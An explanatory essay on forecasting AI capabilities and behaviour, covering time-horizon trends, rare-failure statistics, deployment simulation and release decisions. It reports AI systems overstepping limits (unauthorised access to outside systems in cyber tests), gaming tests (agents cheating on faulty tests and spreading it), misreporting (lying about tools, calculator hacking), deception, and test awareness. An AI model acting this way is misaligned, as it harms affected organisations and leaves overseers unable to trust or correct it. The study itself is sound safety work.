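From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every 196 days, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). METR found that steady doubling fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than linear growth or a curve that shoots up to infinity. The forecast has only two parameters, a starting level and a doubling time, but each data point takes one or two weeks of testing and many hours of human work.

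The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, LessWrong, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, but an error that raises every horizon by the same proportion does not change the doubling time.

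Equal steps on the scale may not be equally hard, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a human. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend line fitted to models that advanced through this easier range could overestimate the speed of later progress.

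The measurements also get worse as models improve. The January 2026 version had 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. By May, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. It has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, but its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still describes measurement as increasingly difficult. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that models are weaker on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff didn't consider any of the results useful.

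A horizon measured on test tasks may also poorly predict performance on ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from capability scores with figures OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' figures.

### One series, several slopes

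A forecaster who accepts steady doubling still has to decide how much past data to use. METR estimated the doubling time over three periods. The forecasts in the table start from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025 and apply each doubling time for 402 days, to the end of 2026.

| Data used for the slope | Doubling time (days) | Forecast horizon, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 | 22 hours |
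| 2023 onwards | 131 | 45 hours |
| 2024 onwards | 89 | 122 hours |

The first and last forecasts differ by a factor of more than five, although they come from the same series and the same formula.

The long line has low variance, because one unusual model hardly moves it. But if progress has sped up, the line is biased, and each new forecast will be too low by a larger factor than the one before. The recent slope adapts to a change of pace but depends on few models. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, while the estimate for the whole series stayed at 196, partly because METR kept its old figures for the earliest models. With the 109-day doubling time, the third forecast would be 69 hours instead of 122.

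Using only the last step is riskier still. Claude Opus 4.6 came out about two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. Repeating that rate of growth until the end of 2026 gives roughly 400 hours. But the 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the lower end would mean no growth. Repeating the last change, as the trend-recency heuristic does, is safe enough for flu because the forecast is for one week and the next figure soon corrects it. A forecast for a year ahead multiplies the same error several times before anyone can correct it.

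A compromise is to average the long-run and recent growth rates, as a regularised model would. Giving the first and last rows of the table equal weight produces a doubling time of about 122 days and a forecast of 52 hours. But nothing in the series shows that equal weights are right. The right weights depend on whether the recent speed-up will last, and an expert might be able to predict that better than extrapolation from the trend line.

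### Forecasters against the trend

*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), revisits arguments for very fast progress that year that he had found reasonably compelling. They implied a time horizon of perhaps 8 hours by August, 3.5 times the 2 hours 17 minutes that GPT-5 reached. Extrapolating from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes in February, using Greenblatt's figure of 210 days for the historical doubling time, would have predicted about 96 minutes, which is too low by a factor of only 1.4. Greenblatt thought the fast scenario was plausible, but it was not his central forecast, so this comparison tests the arguments more than his forecasting.

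*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in April 2025, included a score of 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August. The real figure that month was about 75 per cent, according to the same comment in the thread that tdo started, so the scenario was about 10 points too high. It was hardly more accurate on this number than a forecast of no progress, which would have repeated the 64 per cent from the time of publication and been about 11 points too low.

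The next example went the other way. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 60 per cent chance that it would be between 15 and 40. Cotra explained on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and that the extra hours allowed for a possible speed-up. Opus 4.6, released within weeks, solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours at least some of the time, and Cotra raised the guess to more than 100 hours. Extrapolating the trend since 2024 would have given a similar figure from the start.

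These are single forecasts that their authors or critics chose to discuss, so they can't show whether experts beat trend lines. Cotra's is also hard to score, because the tasks in use at the time couldn't reliably measure a 24-hour horizon. Greenblatt and Cotra were both right that progress would be faster than the long-run trend, but one overestimated how much faster and the other underestimated it. A forecaster with a good reason to expect a change still has to estimate its size, and writing down the trend at least shows how large an adjustment the forecaster is making.

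### When the trend breaks

The Epoch Capabilities Index has broken its trend at least once. In an early analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the best models improved by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. It later dated the change to September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and estimated 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The date of the break is therefore uncertain by five months, even with hindsight.

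The best model in September 2024 scored 136.6 on the index. A forecaster who continued the old pace of 8 points a year from there would have predicted about 154 for November 2026, and one who used the new pace would have predicted about 167. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month, according to Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*. The first prediction would have been 20 points too low and the second 7 points too low, or half a year's progress at the new pace. When the index was launched, Epoch AI found that 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so even a 7-point error is substantial.

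One high score doesn't establish a new trend, since it might reflect either the start of faster progress or a single developer catching up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist looked at each company separately and found that the 2024 acceleration appears only in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in late 2025. On this view, each company sped up once, perhaps when it began large-scale training in reasoning, and the frontier followed whichever company was ahead. If so, a forecaster who counts two industry-wide accelerations and expects a third would be misreading the data.

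Others think AI is now speeding up its own development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR investigation which estimated that Anthropic's progress was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed most of the increase to AI's contribution to research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check these conclusions.

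*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, shows a sharper break in trend. It reports the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models on a sample of the company's own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to these results, leaving out an internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

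However, loss is a poor guide to the scores of finished models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Forecasts of benchmark scores based on loss would have missed the rapid improvement over those years. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), makes the narrower claim that loss is useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining.

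The sevenfold change may therefore not carry over to benchmarks. It may also be partly an artefact of OpenAI's sample of unseen code, which the company says is small. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has suggested another possible reason why capability indices haven't shown the same break, which is that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning.

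The explanation for a break matters more to a forecaster than its size. The LessWrong author gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research and computing power all at once. If so, the steep slope is temporary, and extrapolating it would make forecasts far too optimistic. Cotra considers the opposite case in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), where faster AI research produces better AI researchers and the acceleration compounds. Extrapolating that acceleration would mean superintelligence within a year, and a straight line through the recent points would be much too low.

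Adding a third or fourth parameter to the trend can't show which of these explanations is right, because both fit the few models released since early 2026. More models would help show whether the pace has changed. In simulations with an earlier version of its index, Epoch AI could reliably detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But a forecast for the next year also depends on when a speed-up will end, which is harder to know than whether one has begun.

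## Predicting behaviour in real use

Even with a perfect forecast of next year's benchmark scores, we would not know how much useful work a model will do once people rely on it, or how often it will do something harmful.

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026, beating GPT-6 Astra's record of 169. At the recent pace of progress, a five-point gain takes about four months. The two models are much further apart on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often reviewers judge an AI agent's work on real freelance projects to be at least as good as a human professional's. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

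A steep enough S-shaped curve could produce this gap. In Epoch AI's formula, these two scores imply a steepness of about 0.2 and a difficulty of about 176. With a steepness of 0.1, the 5 extra points on the index would have raised the score from 21 per cent to only about 30.

The curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through any two such points, and the fit alone doesn't show that the curve is right. Older results allow a rough check. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent completed 2.5 per cent of the projects. For a model at GPT-5's level of 150, the curve predicts less than 1 per cent. The gap is small in percentage points, but the actual rate was nearly four times the prediction.

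GPT-6.2 Astra would be a better check, because Epoch AI reported in November that it roughly tied with Fable 5.2 on the index. If general capability explains the gap, GPT-6.2 Astra should complete about 40 per cent of the projects. If it completes far fewer, Fable's result is probably due more to Anthropic's focus on agents, or to the set-up Anthropic chose for its own model.

A curve this steep would be hard to use for forecasting even if it were right. An error of 3 points in the index would move the forecast for Fable 5.2 from 41 per cent to 28 or 56.

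The curve may be steep because the projects are long. Suppose a project has 20 steps and one bad step spoils it. An agent that gets each step right 92.5 per cent of the time completes 21 per cent of such projects, while one that does so 95.7 per cent of the time completes 41 per cent. This is only a sketch, because real agents can sometimes fix their mistakes, but it shows how a 3-point gain in reliability could double the amount of usable work.

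### Right once and right every time

A single accuracy figure doesn't show how consistent a model is. Suppose models A and B both answer 97 per cent of questions correctly on one try. Model A always fails on the same 3 per cent of questions, while model B has a 3 per cent chance of failing each time it answers any question. If someone asks every question four times, model A is right all four times on 97 per cent of them, but model B on only 0.97⁴, or about 89 per cent. Users can learn which questions to avoid with model A, but they can't predict when model B will fail.

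*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured consistency on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. On the strictest measure, a model passes a family only if it is consistently right across repeated tries and across the variants.

The five best of 18 models got between 96 and 98 per cent of the questions right on a single try. On the strict measure of consistency, they averaged 85.8 per cent and ranged from 80.5 to 92.4. Models within 2 points of each other on ordinary accuracy can thus be almost 12 points apart in consistency, and a forecaster couldn't tell from the ordinary scores alone which models were more consistent. The same five models passed every question family on a lenient measure that allows for failed tries, so they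 can solve these problems but don't always do so.

The failure rates on this test don't predict failure rates in everyday use. The researchers built each family around a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so the test has a far higher share of questions that models tend to get wrong than ordinary work does. Almost three quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so someone who uses a model only for text should expect fewer failures.

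### What a clean record shows

A failure that happens once in 100,000 uses will probably never occur in testing. The sample average then gives a forecast of zero, which is too confident. A simple correction, known as the rule of three, gives an upper limit instead. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

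(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent. A million uses at that rate would produce about 1,000 failures. The test result is consistent with both that rate and a rate of zero. If the true rate were one in 10,000, a test of 3,000 trials would show no failures 74 per cent of the time, and a million uses would still produce about 100 failures. Lowering the bound to one failure per million uses requires 3 million trials without a failure.

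The formula requires no information about the model, so it is a natural reference predictor for rare failures, but it assumes that the trials are independent. If a developer runs 30 prompts 100 times each, the 3,000 trials cover only 30 different situations, and the bound on the share of situations that cause failures is about 10 per cent. The formula also assumes that the tester notices every failure. If a detector catches only half of them, the bound doubles.

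The largest prediction errors occur when real use differs from the tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic found three by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth in transcripts that this search had missed, from runs with internet access. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

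The overall rate of four in 481 million, or about one in 120 million, is almost meaningless as a forecast because all four cases happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The models ran without their usual cyber safeguards, and a configuration error had connected them to the open internet even though their instructions described a simulation. The chance of trouble is far higher than average in another run under those conditions, and presumably lower than average in a conversation about recipes.

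The rate was much higher in another case. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and the cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. That is 21 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 11 to 35 per cent. Those 43 runs are more useful for planning a similar test than millions of harmless conversations.

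### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

The rule of three treats every harmless answer alike, although some come much closer to failure than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this difference by measuring, for each test query, the probability p that the model gives a harmful answer. They measure p either by sampling many answers or from the probabilities the model assigns to its own words. They then work out how p rises among the riskiest queries and extrapolate to a larger number of queries.

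They first convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, among the highest scores, the share of queries above a given score should follow

ln(share above ψ) = aψ + b

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the score of the riskiest query out of n, they set the share to 1/n and read the score off the line.

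The first two rows of this table come from an invented test of 1,000 queries. On the line through them, −ln p shrinks by a quarter each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

| Riskiest query out of | Chance of a harmful answer | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | measured |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | measured |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% | forecast |

Even if the test produced no harmful answers, the forecast is that at least one of a million users will find a query that produces a harmful answer about one time in 18.

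The researchers compared this tail method with a simpler one that fits a normal curve to all the scores, not only the top ten. They used queries asking for instructions for 19 dangerous substances, with tests of 100 to 1,000 queries and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. For the riskiest query, the tail method missed by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, and the simpler method by 2.4 powers of ten, or a factor of about 250. The tail method was within a factor of ten 72 per cent of the time. Underestimates of the risk, which give a developer false confidence, occurred in 34 per cent of cases with the tail method and 72 per cent with the simpler one.

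The tail method predicts better even though it ignores between 90 and 99 per cent of the measurements. Typical queries are a misleading guide to extreme ones, so a curve fitted to all the measurements is badly biased for extreme queries. The tail method has higher variance, because a line fitted to ten points is noisier than one fitted to 1,000, but its lower bias more than makes up for this. The result resembles the less-is-more effect in Gigerenzer's contests but has a different cause, since simple methods did well there by having lower variance.

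Jones and colleagues also tried the tail method on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, varying the instructions a developer might give the model. It had less than half the error of the simpler method on individual questions, but the two were about equal on measures that combined ten questions. The main comparison doesn't include an equivalent of the naïve method, such as assuming that the worst query in use will be only as risky as the worst one in the test.

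All these results depend on the assumption that deployment queries come from the same source as the test queries. The largest simulated deployment for any forecast was 500,000 queries. People who want harmful instructions will change their approach after a refusal, and none of the experiments tested how accurate the forecasts would be in that case.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer can make tests more like real use by running them on what users actually write. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this.

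1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed.
2. Cut each one off after a message from the user.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Use another model to check the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and look for new kinds.
5. Treat the rate of each kind as the forecast, and measure the same rate again after release.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour after the model's release but before looking at the results. They compared these forecasts with the previous model's rate (the naïve method) and with a conventional test made of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before. They converted the test's results into a rate using those from earlier models.

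The table gives a selection of the results, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.4 in use | Simulation | Previous model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 56.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 |

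The simulation was closer than the previous rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but on the researchers' main measure it had no advantage on average. The typical error across all 20 categories was a factor of about 1.75 for the simulation and 1.8 for the previous rate. The simulation did about as well as reusing the previous rate, even though it required generating and grading hundreds of thousands of replies.

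Williams and colleagues point out that many rates barely changed between the two models, which favours the previous rate as a predictor. The simulation was closer than the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. That fairly describes where the simulation helps, but nobody knows before a release which rates will change. A forecaster could only pick out the categories where the simulation itself predicts a change that large. In the published figures, the simulation was closer in 4 of those 8 categories, no better than the previous rate.

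Most of the largest errors seem fixable. For example, the simulation's estimate was 21 times too low for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through the same system and found that the error came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments, rather than a change in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since fixed what the researchers suspect was the main cause, but they can't test whether the forecasts are now more accurate than the previous rate until another release.

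The simulation can also reveal new kinds of failure, an advantage that these error figures don't measure. The naïve method can never do this because it needs an earlier rate to copy. Calculator hacking, for example, first appeared in GPT-5.1, so it had no earlier rate. In a later analysis, the researchers found that a simulation would have revealed it before release, though this is limited evidence because it concerns only one fairly common behaviour.

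The simulation was more accurate than the conventional test, which used difficult prompts, in 6 of the 9 categories that both covered. Over three releases, rates in those categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of them, compared with 7 for the difficult prompts. In the extremism category, the difficult prompts missed an increase because no model gave a bad answer to any of them. The test score stayed at zero while the rate in real use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000.

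Models may also behave differently when they can tell that they are being tested. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts from every conventional test as tests, but only about 5 per cent each of the real and simulated conversations.

People outside OpenAI can't replay its private conversations, so the researchers repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still small enough to separate common failures from rare ones.

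Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and websites that change. The researchers had a language model simulate the agent's tools, giving it access to the original files and records of past tool use. A second model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones, and was right only about half the time, no better than guessing. The method cannot yet predict catastrophes, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

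### When other agents change the rate

Replaying old conversations assumes that a new model will be used in similar settings to the old one. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how poorly the past rate of a behaviour can predict its future rate when the setting changes but the model stays the same.

Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. Agents could respond honestly, by submitting correct code that failed this test or by reporting the fault. They could also cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which the instructions prohibited. When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's code, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated.

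For 1,000 agents, the rate from solo tests predicts 70 cheats, but the actual rate would give 940. Running more solo tests would have made the forecast more precise but no more accurate.

Small details of the setting had large effects. When single agents read one extra sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen anyone else do so. Even with an AI reviewer that rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. But when the same networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so a forecast of contagion based on the first problem would again have been wrong.

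The effect also depends on the model. A single accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1, but from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat, so by the rule of three its cheating rate in this setting is probably below 3.6 per cent. This may not hold in other team settings, since Vaid cites a different experiment in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

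Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results don't show how often such outbreaks start in ordinary work. They do strongly support using a small test in the right setting, because the 84 trials with an accepted cheat in view are better evidence of how a team of agents behaves than any number of solo trials.

### Evidence for a release decision

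Targeted tests can change a company's release plans. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

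Copying the previous model's rates would have predicted no change and given OpenAI no reason to stop the release. The tests were therefore valuable to OpenAI, but their accuracy is unknown because the public never used GPT-6.1 Astra, which leaves no real use to compare with the forecast. The same will be true whenever a company withholds a model because of its test results.

It is harder to use tests to show that a model is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that experience with the company's earlier models makes severe and pervasive misalignment unlikely in its current ones. This argument applies the naïve method to whole models, and the rule of three shows that it is weak evidence on its own. If ten earlier models had all been free of the problem, the upper bound on the chance that the next one has it would still be 26 per cent. (With so few trials, the exact formula gives a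 lower figure than 3/n.) The billions of requests each model had handled wouldn't lower that bound, because for a flaw that runs through a whole model, each model counts as one trial. The report also argues from Anthropic's training methods and from direct tests of the current models.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give METR's judgement of that evidence in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess is that Anthropic is right that the risk of catastrophe is low, but mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, and less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and aren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic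 could have blocked or censored the review but removed nothing.

Better statistics wouldn't solve the problem METR describes, because it is unclear what the tests measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on them. If so, even with a thousand clean results, the 3/n bound would apply only to how a model behaves on alignment benchmarks.

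METR's main reason for thinking the risk is low also gets weaker as models become more capable. Anthropic lists sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its own argument, and a record of safe behaviour from less capable models can't show when such a change will come.

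## Using simple predictors next to evaluations

A developer has a reason to skip an expensive test if a simple rule forecasts the model's results about as well. But if the model has changed in a way the rule can't detect, the skipped test might have revealed the change. Researchers and regulators have proposed several ways to use simple predictors, depending on whether they worry more about running unnecessary tests or missing changes in the model.

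### Replace, compare, warn or leave out

The argument for replacing some evaluations with simple predictors is that testing is expensive. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* makes this argument for ordinary benchmarks, where a developer can skip tests whose scores BenchPress forecasts reliably. The European Commission's research centre, JRC, recommends tiered safety testing, in which only some models go through the more rigorous and costly evaluations. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, already allows a version of this. A company can do without independent outside evaluators if its model scores no higher on lightweight benchmarks than an earlier model that counts as safe, and some further conditions are met.

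The savings have limits. BenchPress is much less accurate when only one of a new model's scores is known, so a developer has to run several tests before skipping the rest. A tier based on capability works only if danger rises with capability, but Vaid's agents cheated far more often in teams than alone, with no change in capability.

A stricter position is that every elaborate forecast should have to beat a simple one. Chan argues in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* that researchers can assess how well they understand AI systems by predicting the results of evaluations before running them. A simple baseline makes that a better test, because someone who repeats the previous model's score will often be nearly right without understanding anything. In *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?*, a proposal on an online forum, turntrout goes much further and suggests that developers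 might have to pass a prediction test at regular checkpoints before they continue training. Turntrout no longer thinks passing would be enough to show a model is safe, but would still consider the test as one tool among several.

It makes sense to trust an evaluation's numerical forecasts only if they beat a simple baseline, but an evaluation that fails this test can still be worth running. OpenAI's replay of real conversations was no more accurate on average than the previous model's rates, but it could have revealed calculator hacking before release, which no earlier rate could have done.

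Simple predictors can also serve only as a warning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 fits a straight line to the scores of the company's earlier best models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, then checks how far above the line a new model scores. Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0, above the line by about the same margin as other recent models of its class, so Anthropic sees no further acceleration.

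An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, did set off the alarm. According to *Overview*, a summary of that model's system card, progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where Anthropic placed the break. Anthropic attributed the jump to research by people rather than by AI, and now thinks it raised the trend line once without making later progress faster.

This kind of alarm misses a lot. The 95 per cent interval for Mythos 5.1 runs from 158.2 to 169.0, so only a large surprise would stand out. The index may also barely move when a model improves in one area. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that one of Anthropic's internal models was only 1.5 points ahead on the index, or about a month's progress, but made a big jump on a test of how well models can stand in for the company's researchers. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic deliberately gave this model few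 general skills. A developer that ran the detailed test only after an alarm from the index would have missed the jump.

Leaving out simple predictors makes it harder to notice when an elaborate forecast adds nothing. The argument for leaving them out is that a run of good forecasts makes people complacent. *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* raises a related doubt about prediction in general. Predicting a model's behaviour on other tasks may not help anyone predict a treacherous turn, in which a model cooperates until it is in a position to act against its developers. This is a good reason not to treat a forecasting record as proof of safety, but it applies to elaborate forecasts as well as simple ones.

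### A procedure

Running both kinds of forecast side by side takes five steps.

1. Name the quantity and the shift. "Coding ability" is too vague to forecast, but "the share of SWE-bench Verified that the model solves with a minimal agent" is precise enough. Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend a similar start for any claim based on a benchmark: state the conclusion, list the conditions it depends on, look for evidence for and against them, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.
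2. Fix the reference predictor before seeing any results, including the data it uses. The blogger abstatisticalconsulting, in *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, forecasts METR's time horizons from Anthropic's index. When Anthropic scored Claude Opus 4.8 on 11 evaluations instead of the usual 25, the older models' scores shifted slightly too, and the blogger had to recalculate the formula. Without a saved copy of the old scores, nobody could check the old forecasts fairly.
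3. Record both forecasts with intervals, and choose the measure of error. An 80 per cent interval should contain the result about four times out of five.
4. Score both forecasts on the same cases. If the elaborate method can't produce a forecast for one release, the simple rule's error on that release has to stay out of the comparison as well.
5. Investigate large disagreements, if possible before the result is known. If each forecast typically misses by 5 points and the misses are unrelated, the two will differ by more than 10 points about one time in six. A developer with a few releases a year can afford to look into every gap of that size. The cause may be a faulty test set-up, leaked questions or a real change in the model.

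The right reference predictor depends on the shift. These are reasonable choices for the five prediction tasks.

| Task | Reference predictor | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger model on a known benchmark | The model's average on a random sample of questions | At least 50 of its own answers |
| A benchmark the model has not taken | The benchmark's average, adjusted by how far the model is usually above or below average | A table of published scores |
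| Unfamiliar questions | The model's past success rate at the same difficulty, rated from 1 to 5 | Past results and a rating for each question |
| A model not yet released | A trend line, adjusted by the last model's distance from it | Past scores and release dates |
| Behaviour in deployment | The previous model's rate in the same setting | Records of real use |

For an unreleased model, a forecaster can use the recent slope of Epoch AI's index. To predict how often a model will misbehave in deployment, the forecaster should use the previous model's rate from the most recent weeks, because Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in use than it changed between that model and the next. Updates to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this variation. If the previous model has no recorded failures, the rule of three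 gives an upper bound on its failure rate.

### Persistence and climatology

The adjusted trend line comes from weather forecasting. Repeating today's weather, called persistence, is hard to beat as a forecast for the next day, and the long-term average, called climatology, is hard to beat for a day several weeks away.

The better choice depends on how quickly unusual weather fades. Let r be the correlation between today's departure from the average and the departure on the day being forecast, and let σ be the standard deviation of those departures. The expected squared errors are

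persistence: 2σ²(1 − r)

climatology: σ²

Persistence is therefore more accurate when r is above 0.5. A combined forecast takes the long-term average and adds r times today's departure from it. Its expected squared error is σ²(1 − r²), which is never larger than the error of either other forecast.

Suppose the average for the date is 15 degrees, today is 21 degrees and σ is 4 degrees. If r is 0.7 for tomorrow, the combined forecast is 15 + 0.7 × 6 = 19.2 degrees. Its typical error is 2.9 degrees, compared with 3.1 for persistence and 4.0 for climatology. If r is 0.1 for a day two weeks away, the combined forecast is 15.6 degrees. This forecast is hardly more accurate than climatology, and the typical error of persistence has grown to 5.4 degrees.

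For AI models, the trend line can serve as climatology, and the last model's distance from the line as today's departure. After Mythos Preview, a forecaster who assumed that r was zero would have expected the next model in its class to fall back to the old line, and that forecast would have been too low. A forecast with r close to 1 would have been about right. But nobody can estimate r from a single jump. Meteorologists can use thousands of days to measure how fast a warm spell fades, while most AI developers release only a few major models a year.

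### Five invented releases

A few releases give little evidence about which predictor is better, as an invented example shows. A developer forecasts the benchmark scores of five models, once with a trend line as the reference predictor and once with a detailed evaluation. The number in brackets is the difference between each forecast and the actual score.

| Release | Actual score | Trend line | Evaluation-based forecast | Average of the two |
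|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 38 (6) | 39 (5) | 38.5 (5.5) |
| 2 | 50 | 54 (4) | 45 (5) | 49.5 (0.5) |
| 3 | 60 | 55 (5) | 56 (4) | 55.5 (4.5) |
| 4 | 77 | 68 (9) | 81 (4) | 74.5 (2.5) |
| 5 | 80 | 86 (6) | 86 (6) | 86 (6) |
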